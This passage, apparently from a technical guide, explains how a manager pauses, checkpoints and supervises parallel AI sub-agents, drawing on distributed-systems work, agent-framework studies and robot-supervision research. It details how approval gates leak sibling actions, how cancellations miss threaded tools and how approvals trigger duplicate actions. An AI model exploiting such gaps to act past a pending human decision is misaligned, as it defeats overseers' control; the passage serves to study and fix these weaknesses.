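Pausing C together with D avoids this problem and lets A and B continue with the code and the tests. But the manager needs to know which agents depend on C, and the orchestrator's plan shows only the intended dependencies. In another run from Li and colleagues' study, two sub-agents happened to use the same temporary folder for their test files. One deleted and recreated the folder, and the other unknowingly carried on with the wrong files. In the release, B's tests might read the customer database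 without anyone having mentioned it, and the manager would then need to pause B too.

The manager can avoid working this out by pausing all four agents. That makes sense when the cause of the problem is unknown, or when all four share it, as they would if the orchestrator had given them the wrong definition of a customer. However, pausing all four loses more time, and each agent then has to restart properly.

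A long pause can also cause damage. Databases use locks to stop two programs from changing the same record at once. If the operating system freezes C's script in the middle of a batch, the script keeps its locks, and the company's website may be unable to update those customers until C continues. If the connection times out first, the database typically undoes the batch and releases the locks, so C is wrong about its progress when it resumes. C's login and any MCP task it was waiting for may also have expired by then, since a server can delete a task once its stated lifetime has passed.

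The agents' plans also go out of date. Customers keep changing their subscriptions while C is paused, so if C made its list of accounts in the morning and resumes in the afternoon, it should make the list again. The saved conversation ends where the pause began and doesn't show that hours have passed, so the harness or the manager has to add a message about how long the pause lasted and what changed.

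To resume several parallel branches that are waiting for a person, a program using Deep Agents has to match each answer to the right pause by its identifier. If one agent has asked for several approvals at once, the answers have to come in the same order as the requests. A mix-up could apply the manager's approval of a test run to D's first mailing.

### A consistent stopping point

Even when the manager pauses all four agents with one key, they don't stop at the same instant. Suppose C saves its state after 12,000 records, but D receives the pause signal 30 seconds later. In those 30 seconds, C's script finishes another batch and D writes an email about record 12,500, quoting the record's new plan name. D's saved state now reflects a change that C's saved state doesn't include. If C restarts from its saved state with a new instruction to skip closed accounts, it may not repeat that change,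 but D will still have the email.

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents. In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method for recording the state of several computers that share no clock and communicate only by messages. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, where the scene is too wide for one picture and several photographers have to combine theirs. The computers' combined record must be consistent, so if it shows that a message was received, it must also show that the message was sent.

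Their method uses a special message called a marker:

1. One computer records its own state. It then sends a marker to every computer it communicates with, before it sends them anything else.
2. A computer that receives its first marker records its own state and sends markers in the same way.
3. Each computer also keeps any messages that arrive from another computer after it has recorded its state but before that computer's marker arrives. These messages were in transit and belong to the snapshot.

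With this method, C would save its state after 12,000 records and send D a marker before announcing the next batch. D would get the marker first, so its saved state couldn't include anything from C's later messages. The third rule preserves messages that C had sent but D hadn't yet read. Without it, a restored D might wait forever for an announcement that C had already sent.

The method assumes that messages arrive in order, that none get lost, and that the computers influence each other only through those messages. The last assumption is a bigger obstacle for agents, because D can read record 12,500 straight from the database without receiving a marker first. For the snapshot to work, the database would have to take part, for example by labelling each record with its batch number so that D could ignore batches C hasn't announced. The computers also keep working while they record the snapshot,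 so Chandy and Lamport's method provides a state to return to but doesn't pause them.

In 1990, Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee described how to pause part of a running system so that it can be replaced without shutting down the rest. They call a part passive when it has finished the exchanges it started and starts no new ones, although it still answers requests from others. It is quiescent, and safe to remove or change, when it also isn't answering any request and no other part will send it one. To make C quiescent, the software therefore has to make C passive, along with every agent that can directly or indirectly ask C for something.

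Suppose D asks C to confirm each customer's new plan before it finishes an email. If the software freezes C first, D gets stuck partway through an email. Under Kramer and Magee's approach, D finishes its current email but starts no new ones, and C keeps answering until D has finished. Then C completes its batch and stops. A and B can keep working throughout, provided they never call on C.

This orderly pause takes time, and it relies on every exchange ending within a reasonable period. Kramer and Magee assumed that it would, but an agent's exchange with a sibling might last half an hour. An orderly pause is also the wrong choice when finishing the current work would cause harm. If D is about to send an incorrect email to 50,000 customers, the manager should block its access to the mail service immediately and repair D's inconsistent records afterwards, which would be easier than apologising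 to every customer.

### What a checkpoint can restore

A checkpoint usually contains the conversation so far, the agent's position in its work and any unanswered requests. Approval gates in Deep Agents require a component that saves checkpoints. The example in LangChain's documentation keeps checkpoints in the program's memory, which is fine for a demonstration, but they would be lost in a restart. *Human in the Loop*, from the documentation of another agent toolkit, Strands Agents, advises developers to add a session manager if the program doesn't otherwise keep its state between requests.

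Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's saved state but leaves the outside world as it is. In Claude Code, pressing Esc twice lets the user return the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. This would undo most of A's work, but it wouldn't reverse a change to a customer record or recall an email.

A resumed agent can make new mistakes if its memory doesn't match the world. Suppose C saves a checkpoint, converts a batch and crashes before saving another. On resuming, C has no record of the batch and converts it again. This does no harm if the script sets the plan name to a fixed value, because setting it twice gives the same result. Programmers call such an action idempotent. Sending an email and charging a credit card aren't idempotent. For these, the tool can attach a unique number to each action and refuse to repeat an action with the same number.

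A cancellation leaves a similar gap in the conversation, a tool call without a result. Deep Agents repairs the conversation automatically so that the model can continue, but someone still has to check whether the tool acted before the cancellation reached it.

When a checkpoint can't reverse an action, the remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund, which returns the customer's money but leaves both payments on the bank statement. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out the idea for databases in 1987. They divided a long job into short transactions, gave each one a compensation, and had the system run the compensations in reverse order if the job failed partway. They accepted that this wouldn't always restore the original state, because other programs could have used the results in the meantime.

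| Agent | What the company can restore | What needs a compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| A | The code, from version control | Nothing, until the release |
| B | The test machine, by resetting it | Nothing, though the cost remains |
| C | The database, from the backup, which loses customers' recent changes | Writing the old plan name back into the closed accounts |
| D | Unsent drafts | A correction to everyone who received a wrong email |

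For C, the compensating action is better than restoring the backup because it leaves other customers' changes alone. It requires a list of the accounts C changed and their previous values, which C can provide only if it saved them before it started. The compensating action is also a side effect, and a correction sent to the wrong 50,000 people would be a second incident, so the manager should put it behind an approval gate as well.

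### When a deadline stops the whole group

Li and colleagues' October 2026 study contains many examples of groups that stopped at an inconvenient moment. The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, once with parallel sub-agents and once without, for 2,124 runs in all. The model, instructions and time limit were the same in both conditions. Most tasks were large, such as rebuilding a whole program from its documentation, but 100 were short repairs to existing code, included for comparison.

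Parallel sub-agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens and usually took longer. Depending on the product, the share of tasks solved fell by as much as 11.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 2.3, although parallel sub-agents did better on the largest tasks.

The researchers then read all 1,062 runs in the parallel condition, with two people independently labelling each one. They found coordination failures in 650 runs and counted 804 instances in four categories.

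| Category | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | One agent overwrites another's finished file |
| Managing sub-agents after they start | 233 | A sub-agent ends before it returns its result |
| Dividing up the work | 229 | Too many investigations leave no time to write the program |
| Passing on information | 75 | A replacement repeats its predecessor's work |

Sub-agents that ended too early accounted for 128 instances, more than any other pattern in their category. In one case, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the orchestrator gave 20 sub-agents one or more commands each to write and waited for all of them. It assumed they had two hours. Two reported back before the deadline ended the other 18. Five of those 18 had saved code in the shared folder without reporting it. The orchestrator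 never got to combine or check the parts. The resulting program built, but it lacked some commands and passed only 92 of 440 tests.

Claude Code ran into a similar problem when it tried to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. Its orchestrator began writing the new program while some sub-agents investigated ten areas of tailspin's behaviour and others criticised the findings. The deadline stopped the unfinished sub-agents before they returned their results, and the orchestrator's program couldn't be built.

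The deadline alone doesn't explain the poor results. On the set of tasks that includes seqtk, Kimi Code passed an average of 1.7% of tests with sub-agents and 1.5% without them, and it typically used up its 40 minutes either way. Li and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition, and some runs with a labelled failure passed every test. Nobody supervised the agents, so the study can't show how well a person would have handled the pause. But a deadline stops a group much as a manager does by ending everything at once, and the seqtk case shows how much finished work can be lost when the orchestrator accepts results only from the complete batch.

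Codex delivers each sub-agent's result separately, so its orchestrator can use the first result while the other sub-agents are still working. Sub-agents can also save their progress where a successor will find it. Li and colleagues counted 25 instances in which a replacement started over without its predecessor's findings. If C saved a list of converted accounts outside itself after every batch, the manager could stop it at short notice and still know where to resume.

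## Does a pause hold back every action?

An approval gate holds back the action it guards, but other agents working in parallel may carry on. Suppose the release manager has put a gate on C's access to the live database but forgotten to put one on D's mailing. C asks for permission, and the screen shows that the release is waiting for an answer, so the manager assumes nothing irreversible will happen in the meantime. But D requested its email tool in the same step as C made its request, and the first mailing goes out while the manager is still reading. If the manager then rejects the database change, 1,000 customers will already have an email about a plan name that won't appear in their accounts.

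Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, calls this a sibling leak. In July 2026 he published tests of six widely used agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents). The leak occurred in all five that can ask for approval before an action. Khan also found that some actions happened twice after a pause, and some took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

### Four conditions for a real stop

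Khan's standard for a stop has four conditions:

1. An action that needs a person's approval doesn't take effect before the person decides.
2. If the person rejects the action, it never takes effect, even if the agent requests it again.
3. When paused work resumes, an action that has already taken effect doesn't happen a second time.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

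The conditions apply only to changes in the outside world, so B could keep calculating test results for another minute after a cancellation without violating any condition.

People could disagree about which actions "need approval" under the first condition. In Khan's tests, the leaked action was on a branch next to the gate, not behind it. A framework developer could reply that nobody asked for approval of D's email, so nothing went wrong. Khan answers that a person who requires approval for a refund isn't thinking about how the software schedules its branches and expects the refund to wait. That argument is convincing for the refund but less so for a sibling action that nobody mentioned, although a manager who sees "waiting for approval" could easily assume that the whole release is waiting.

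### The leak in scripted tests

Khan first ran the frameworks with a script making the choices instead of a language model, so every run was the same and any fault had to come from the framework. He put an approval gate and an action with a side effect on parallel branches of one step, then checked whether the action took effect while the run was waiting for approval.

A pause held back every action in LangGraph (the LangChain framework underneath Deep Agents), its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangGraph.js shares LangGraph's design, so these five frameworks represent four separate designs. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause that could hold the action back.

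A faster manager couldn't have prevented any of these leaks, because the sibling's action finished within the same step that triggered the pause, before the framework returned control to the program that could relay a decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Khan also varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action leaked in all 20 runs at each length.

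To find out how far the leak extends, he generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight units of work, one approval gate at a random position, and one to three actions with side effects.

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
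| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph therefore finishes the current step and then stops. A developer who knows this can predict the leak and avoid it by making D's mailing wait for C's approval.

Sub-agents in a coding product may be harder to pause together. If C and D each run their own loop, they may not share a step boundary where C's pause would also stop D. D could then keep working until the manager answers. This is an inference from the design, since Khan didn't test Claude Code or Codex.

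Some developers instead want one branch to stop the others. In the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user asked how a safety check could stop an agent running on a parallel branch. According to one respondent, LangGraph's interrupt function never stops a sibling branch. If the check raises an error instead, LangGraph cancels any siblings that are still running. Those siblings may already have acted, so the respondent recommended finishing the check before the agent starts if even a small leak would be unacceptable.

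### Actions that happen twice

Resuming after a pause can also repeat actions taken before it. LangGraph divides a workflow into nodes, and after an approval it reruns the paused node from the beginning. If D's node sends a test email and then asks permission for the full mailing, the test email goes out again when the manager approves. Khan found this duplication in both versions of LangGraph.

LangGraph's users can learn to expect code before an interrupt to run again on resume. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a reply calls this repetition "the contract" and advises developers to put one-time work in an earlier node. Khan's results support the advice. In all 1,000 random workflows, the node containing the gate ran again, but the completed actions were in separate nodes and each happened only once.

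LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the duplication in these tests because they save completed work and reuse it after the pause.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), an August follow-up, casts doubt on that result. LlamaIndex avoids duplicates if the developer separates the work that comes before the question and the work that comes after it into different steps. But its documented method for long waits repeats any work that came before the question in the same step, so developers are warned to make that work safe to repeat. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run won't repeat completed work, but the framework did repeat it after a crash. CrewAI's own saved state looked correct afterwards, and only a separate record of outside actions showed the duplicate. LangGraph also repeated a completed task after a crash, though not after an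 ordinary approval.

The follow-up also found that one approval can trigger the same action several times. Khan had two processes deliver the same approval to a paused LangGraph run at the same moment. The action happened twice in all ten trials on each of two database systems. With 16 processes, it happened 16 times. LangGraph doesn't record the approval as used until the step finishes, so an action that takes ten seconds leaves about ten seconds in which a second delivery can trigger it again.

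Suppose the company's approval page runs on two servers. The manager approves D's mailing, sees no response and clicks again. If the second click reaches the other server while the first mailing is still in progress, customers could get the email twice. If it arrives after the run has finished, LangGraph ignores it.

Changing an earlier answer can also fail. When Khan returned to a saved approval request and answered no instead of yes, LangGraph silently used the earlier yes. This happened in every release he tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, and in all 80 runs with two live Claude models. A manager who went back to reverse a mistaken approval would therefore approve the same action again.

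The results were better when Khan killed the process while a run was waiting for approval. In three frameworks, the request survived and the action happened once after the restart. Khan also published an optional LangGraph add-on that marks an approval as used in the shared database before the action starts. With the add-on, one of the competing processes went ahead and the others got an error.

### Actions after a cancellation or a timeout

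An orphan may survive because of a programming detail that the manager can't see. Khan tested two versions of the same tool by cancelling runs in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. One version used Python's asynchronous functions, which regularly hand back control and can be cancelled at those points, and it stopped cleanly. The other ran on a separate thread that Python's cancellation doesn't reach, so its action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

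LangGraph.js left orphaned operations running even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript can't interrupt such operations once they have started. The forum's suggestion of raising an error also relies on Python's asynchronous cancellation, so it probably wouldn't stop an email tool running on a separate thread.

The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LlamaIndex allowed no actions after the deadline. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools cleanly and did not allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is better than accepting a limit it couldn't enforce. CrewAI waited for the late tool to finish before it reported the timeout, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway.

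The July results for all six frameworks were as follows.

| Framework | Leak during approval | Duplicate after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a thread | Yes* |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | Yes* |
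| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Action finishes before the timeout appears |

\* These versions had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

Khan considers the sibling leak the most serious of these faults, because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. The harm from a duplicate depends on whether the action is idempotent.

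### How often do models trigger the leak?

The scripted tests show what the frameworks allow. To see what real models do, Khan gave them ten tasks, each with one consequential tool, such as a refund, and two harmless look-up tools. GPT-4o requested the consequential tool and a look-up in the same turn in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

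Three other models almost never did it when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their low rates weren't evidence of caution. When he removed the consequential tool and left only the harmless ones, these models still never requested two tools together in 90 trials, whereas GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. When Khan ran Llama 3.3 through another provider, its rate rose from nearly zero to 8%.

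He then took three tasks that had produced the pattern and connected four models to a LangGraph workflow. Each model ran each task 100 times.

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 9% |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0 | 0% |

The total was 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. Whenever a model requested the tools together, the consequential action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o's results were similar in LlamaIndex (121 leaks in 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 in 300).

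These percentages mostly measure how often the models request several tools at once. Khan chose tasks that encouraged this, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026. The test workflow also put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches, so the runs don't show how often an action would get past a gate placed directly in front of it. In the random workflows, no action got past a gate placed there.

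Khan also looked for the pattern in tasks he hadn't written. He ran GPT-4o and Claude through τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines, and recorded 431 turns in which they requested tools. In 71 of these, the model requested at least one action that would need approval, but never alongside a harmless look-up. The models usually gathered information first and acted afterwards. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, while Claude never did.

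By contrast, when a task clearly called for two separate actions, GPT-4o requested both in a single turn in all 500 of Khan's runs. Khan used five such tasks, one of which was to deploy a program and notify the team, and ran each 100 times. Tasks with several actions aren't unusual, at least in τ-bench, whose reference solutions need two or more consequential actions in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

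The results suggest that the leak is rare when one agent works through an ordinary conversation and common when a job consists of independent actions. The τ-bench result gives little reassurance about parallel sub-agents, because even if every model requests one tool at a time, the orchestrator has started C and D together, so their actions can still overlap.

### Three ways to design a pause

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. The argument goes like this:

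1. Branches of the same step can run at the same time, and each branch's actions take effect independently.
2. An approval gate suspends only its own branch. Nobody can answer the request until the framework returns control to the program that delivers the answer.
3. A sibling's action can therefore be ready to take effect while the request is still open.
4. Either something delays that action until the decision, or nothing does. If nothing does, the action leaks.
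5. If the framework's own schedule causes the delay, every sibling with a side effect has to wait for the gate, and the framework loses the benefit of running those actions in parallel.
6. Otherwise, a separate component has to hold the action and release it after the decision.

The framework can therefore run risky actions one after another, accept that some actions will leak through a pause, or send every action through a separate gate that checks it. Khan presents these as design options, not as proof that frameworks can't solve the problem. A framework could include the gate itself, but he prefers to put it outside so that a company can use one gate with several frameworks and keep it when the frameworks change.

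The logic is hard to fault, partly because the options cover almost every case by definition. But the fifth point makes running actions in order sound worse than it often is. A developer can make D's mailing wait for C's approval and let B's tests run as before. The developer may miss a dependency, but this arrangement may be enough for a release with four sub-agents and two dangerous actions.

### A gate outside the framework

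Khan built the third option as a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool does anything with a side effect, a short piece of code around the tool asks SoundGate for permission. The request contains the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and a note on whether it needs a person's approval. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
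2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The tool acts only after a release. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks its next request to send an email. Khan added the gate to all six frameworks without changing their source code, and the Python wrapper is 22 lines long.

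Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with every consequential action going through SoundGate, and none leaked. SoundGate held each action for approval and the simulated operator rejected it, so no action could leak if the gate worked. The result shows that SoundGate works with real models and a real framework, but not that a company would remember to connect every tool.

SoundGate also doesn't extend C's pause to D automatically. If the developer hasn't marked D's mailing as needing approval, the mailing passes the fifth check while C waits. The manager therefore has to decide on the mailing separately, just as with an ordinary gate in front of D's email tool. The approval rules in LangChain's Deep Agents, which developers can override for individual sub-agents, may be enough for the first condition.

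When a person rejects a tool call in Deep Agents, the framework skips the call and by default tells the model not to try it again unless the user asks. The model may not follow that instruction. SoundGate, an outside gate, is stricter because it remembers the rejection and refuses the same action if the agent tries it again.

That memory works only if D uses suitable keys. If D creates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't recognise a repeated email. If D uses the key "plan email" for every customer, only the first customer gets an email. A key that combines the type of email with the customer's number would work, because it stays the same when D retries and differs between customers.

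The gate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with it and 20 without it, and had the software approve every action. SoundGate released all 20 actions that the agent submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and never more than 3.3. The median conversation lasted about 37 seconds with or without the gate. In real use, the wait for the manager's decision would be far longer than the gate's delay.

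This works only if every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions take effect without a check. Khan offers a program that looks for unwrapped tools, but it can miss some, such as those inside other companies' code. A stronger protection is to have Linux block every network connection except the one to the gate. An unwrapped email tool then fails with an error, and someone will notice. Actions that work through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

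SoundGate can't recall an action after releasing it. If D submits the whole mailing as one action, the manager makes a single decision about all 50,000 emails. If SoundGate stops working, the wrapped tools have to wait. Waiting is the right choice for a mailing, but a company would need a plan for an outage in the middle of a release.

### Would a more reliable workflow engine solve it?

For years, companies have run long jobs on durable-execution engines, which record each completed piece of work so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran his four tests on Temporal, one of the best known. Temporal passed the test for duplicates. After a restart, it used the recorded result of an earlier action instead of repeating it.

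The other three tests gave the same results as in the agent frameworks. An action on a parallel branch took effect while the workflow waited for approval. A tool that didn't report back regularly completed its action after a cancellation, whereas one that sent regular signals stopped. A tool that ran past its deadline also completed its action.

Khan doesn't count these as broken promises. Temporal's documentation explains that cancellation needs the tool's cooperation, and it doesn't imply that an approval on one branch pauses the others. SoundGate also worked with Temporal, holding a sibling's action during the pause and refusing it after a rejection.

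In the August study, Khan tested a similar engine, DBOS, on a workflow with one approval and a crash. DBOS didn't repeat the completed action, ignored a second copy of the approval and applied a changed answer. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval. The test didn't include a sibling running in parallel, so DBOS may have the same leak as Temporal. A company that moves its agents to one of these engines can expect fewer duplicate actions, but it still has to decide what should wait during an approval.

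### Public reports and fixes

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for similar problems and found 13 incidents that directly involved a failed stop, all from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work after a pause, five involved parallel approvals, and two involved work that continued after a cancellation.

The five reports about parallel approvals describe related faults, such as software that mixes up two open requests, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. The evidence for the sibling leak itself therefore comes from Khan's experiments. Users may not notice a leak, or may blame the tool for it, so the small number of reports doesn't show that leaks are rare. The 13 incidents can't be used to estimate how common any of these faults are.

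LangGraph's maintainers have fixed some related problems. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* let developers answer several open approval requests at once, but the leak still occurred in version 1.2.7, which Khan used for the live runs. In January 2026, the maintainers closed three bugs that sent approvals to the wrong parallel branch. By version 1.2.9, they had also fixed two faults from earlier releases that made completed work run again after an approval.

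A more general fix was still missing in July. LangGraph's maintainers had an open request to better handle nodes with two approval requests, which can run again after the person answers only one. Khan had also reported that LangGraph saves a task's result and its next checkpoint in no guaranteed order, so a crash between the two saves can make the task run again. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and there were three proposed fixes. None of the six projects seems to have replied publicly to the July study itself.

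## How many agents can one person supervise?

The more agents a person supervises, the harder it is to know when to stop one. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how many robots or drones one person can supervise, without arriving at a single number. The number depends on how long each agent can work without attention, how much attention it then needs, and whether one agent's work affects another's. Among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed, it was most common to run three coding sessions at once.

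### A formula from robotics

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain it with a very simple robot. The user sets a direction, and the robot drives that way until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. While it drives, the user can attend to other robots. Fan-out depends on two lengths of time:

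- Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
- Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back above that level.

Suppose an agent works well for six minutes and then needs one minute of attention. It takes up one minute in every seven, so a person who never rests could look after seven such agents:

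fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1 = 6/1 + 1 = 7

A longer neglect time or a shorter interaction time raises the fan-out, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. The robot might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the user gains nothing.

Interaction time includes choosing a robot, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and turning that decision into an instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become. Understanding takes longer when there are more robots to remember, and longer still when the robots differ. A release manager who turns from A's code to C's customer records has to recall what C is doing and switch to thinking about databases. The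 example's one-minute interaction time would therefore probably grow as the manager took on more agents.

The formula treats all the agents as identical. When they aren't, the manager can add up the share of time each one requires, which is IT ÷ (NT + IT).

*Illustration 4.* The four sub-agents in the release need different amounts of attention.

| Agent | Works alone for | Then needs | Share of the manager's time |
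|---|---|---|---|
| A, code | 16 minutes | 4 minutes | 20% |
| B, tests | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | 10% |
| C, database | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 20% |
| D, emails | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 40% |
| All four | | | 90% |

In theory, the manager has just enough time to supervise the agents. But *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The manager could ask D to collect its drafts, then spend two minutes reading a sample of them every 20 minutes. This would reduce D's share of the manager's time to 10% and the total to 60%, but the manager would not read most of the emails.

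### Adding the time agents spend waiting

In the original formula, the person attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that it spends waiting for them (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the earlier example waits one minute, the fan-out drops from 7 to 6/2 + 1 = 4. The formula counts the minute of waiting as time the person spent on that agent, so the result is cautious. Cummings and Mitchell intend it as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control. Adding agents also lengthens the wait, so a waiting time measured with two agents is a poor guide to the wait with eight.

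A vehicle may wait because its operator is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To find out which matters more, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each operator completed two half-hour trials, one with seven such events and one with 13.

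Each operator used one of four displays, with three operators per display. One display listed the schedule as text, and another showed it as a timeline. A third added suggestions for avoiding busy periods. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was dealing with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier trial and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder trial into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% even with the display that automated arming and firing, and by up to 67% with the others.

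The operators who received suggestions had particular trouble. In quiet moments they kept adjusting the schedule to prevent busy periods later, and overlooked drones that needed immediate help. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even their four drones. A dashboard for AI agents could easily cause the same problem if it keeps suggesting small improvements to the plan.

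The percentages are less reliable than they look. Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so the capacities were calculated from the formula, not observed in people supervising five or six. Each display was tested with three people, so one unusual operator could change the result, and the simulation ran several times faster than real missions. The more useful finding is that operators lost far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to queues, and faster replies from the manager wouldn't help with unnoticed problems.

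Earlier simulation studies found that one person could control one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. There may be no sharp limit. Sycara and Lewis report in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that, in experiments, performance per robot declines smoothly as the team grows, with no sudden drop at the calculated fan-out. A manager who keeps adding agents may therefore end up with too many without seeing an obvious failure.

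### What changes with software agents

The drones in the experiment worked independently. If one missed its target, the other three could still reach theirs. The agents in the release share a database and a goal, so the neglect time of C or D depends on what the other is doing. If D is only drafting emails, the manager can leave C alone for a while and correct any wrong plan names later. But if D sends each email as soon as C has converted the record, even one batch may be too long to leave C alone.

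A drop in performance is also harder to see. The simple robot stops when it reaches a rock, but C converts the wrong accounts just as fast as the right ones. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem with robots, which can drive at full speed towards a target and into a dead end. Users often spotted the dead end before the robot did and stepped in. The researchers therefore considered measuring neglect time until the user intervened, but people intervene sooner with a robot they don't trust. The measurement then mixes how long an agent can safely work alone with how long its supervisor believes it can. A manager who trusts C too much will calculate a fan-out that is too high and see no reason to doubt it.

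The task can also limit how many agents are useful, even when the supervisor could handle more. A third robot doesn't help if there are only two targets, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way. Software agents that need to edit the same file have a similar problem.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without making it better at the job. That would be pointless for most software tasks, but it might be sensible for C, because at half speed it would convert half as many wrong records before the manager came back.

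### One command for all, or one for each

How many agents someone can handle also depends on what they use them for. Sycara and Lewis sort commands by how quickly the person's effort grows with the number of robots, an idea borrowed from how computer scientists compare programs.

| The person's effort | With drones | In the release |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Draw one search area for the whole group | Stop all agents |
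| Grows in proportion to the number | Set a route for each drone | Check each agent's work |
| Grows faster than the number | Time several routes for a simultaneous attack | Resolve a conflict between agents |

"Stop all" takes one key press however many agents are running, provided the software passes the signal to all of them. Conflicts between agents are harder to handle because correcting one agent can create work on another. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. When the operator corrects one robot, the box turns, so the other needs correcting, and then the first does again.

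Something similar could happen in the release if A renames a database field in the code while C's script still uses the old name. The manager tells C to use the new name, B's tests then fail because they expect the old one, and fixing the tests reveals that A missed a file. Four agents form six pairs, eight form 28, and 20 form 190. Most pairs will never conflict, but the manager doesn't know in advance which ones will.

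Sycara and Lewis consider this kind of coordination extremely difficult even with a few robots, and focus their research on the other two kinds. The manager therefore has a good reason to divide the work so that conflicts don't arise, for instance by having A finish the database names before C starts.

Commands to a whole group have a drawback too, because an operator has only a few to choose from. The robots must coordinate among themselves, and their designers fixed most of that behaviour beforehand. "Stop" works for every agent because the operator doesn't need to know what any of them is doing, but "Skip the closed accounts" would mean something different to each of the four agents, and perhaps nothing to B.

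People can still contribute when they direct groups. In one experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, 32 participants steered a simulated swarm that collected information. A program written for the task outperformed them in open spaces, but they outperformed the program in more complex surroundings if they could select groups of robots and give each group an order.

One person can supervise a very large number of agents by commanding them in groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that one commander could supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds in a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often rose above the threshold for overload. Nobody could steer 100 robots one at a time, so a result like this has to rely on group commands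 and on robots that manage the details themselves. A commander can also complete a mission without noticing every robot that goes wrong, whereas one wrong sub-agent could spoil the release.

### How developers keep track of parallel sessions

Research on people who supervise AI agents is much newer. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Half were doctoral students on internships, and the others included software engineers, researchers and managers. On average, they spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions running and 49% with one.

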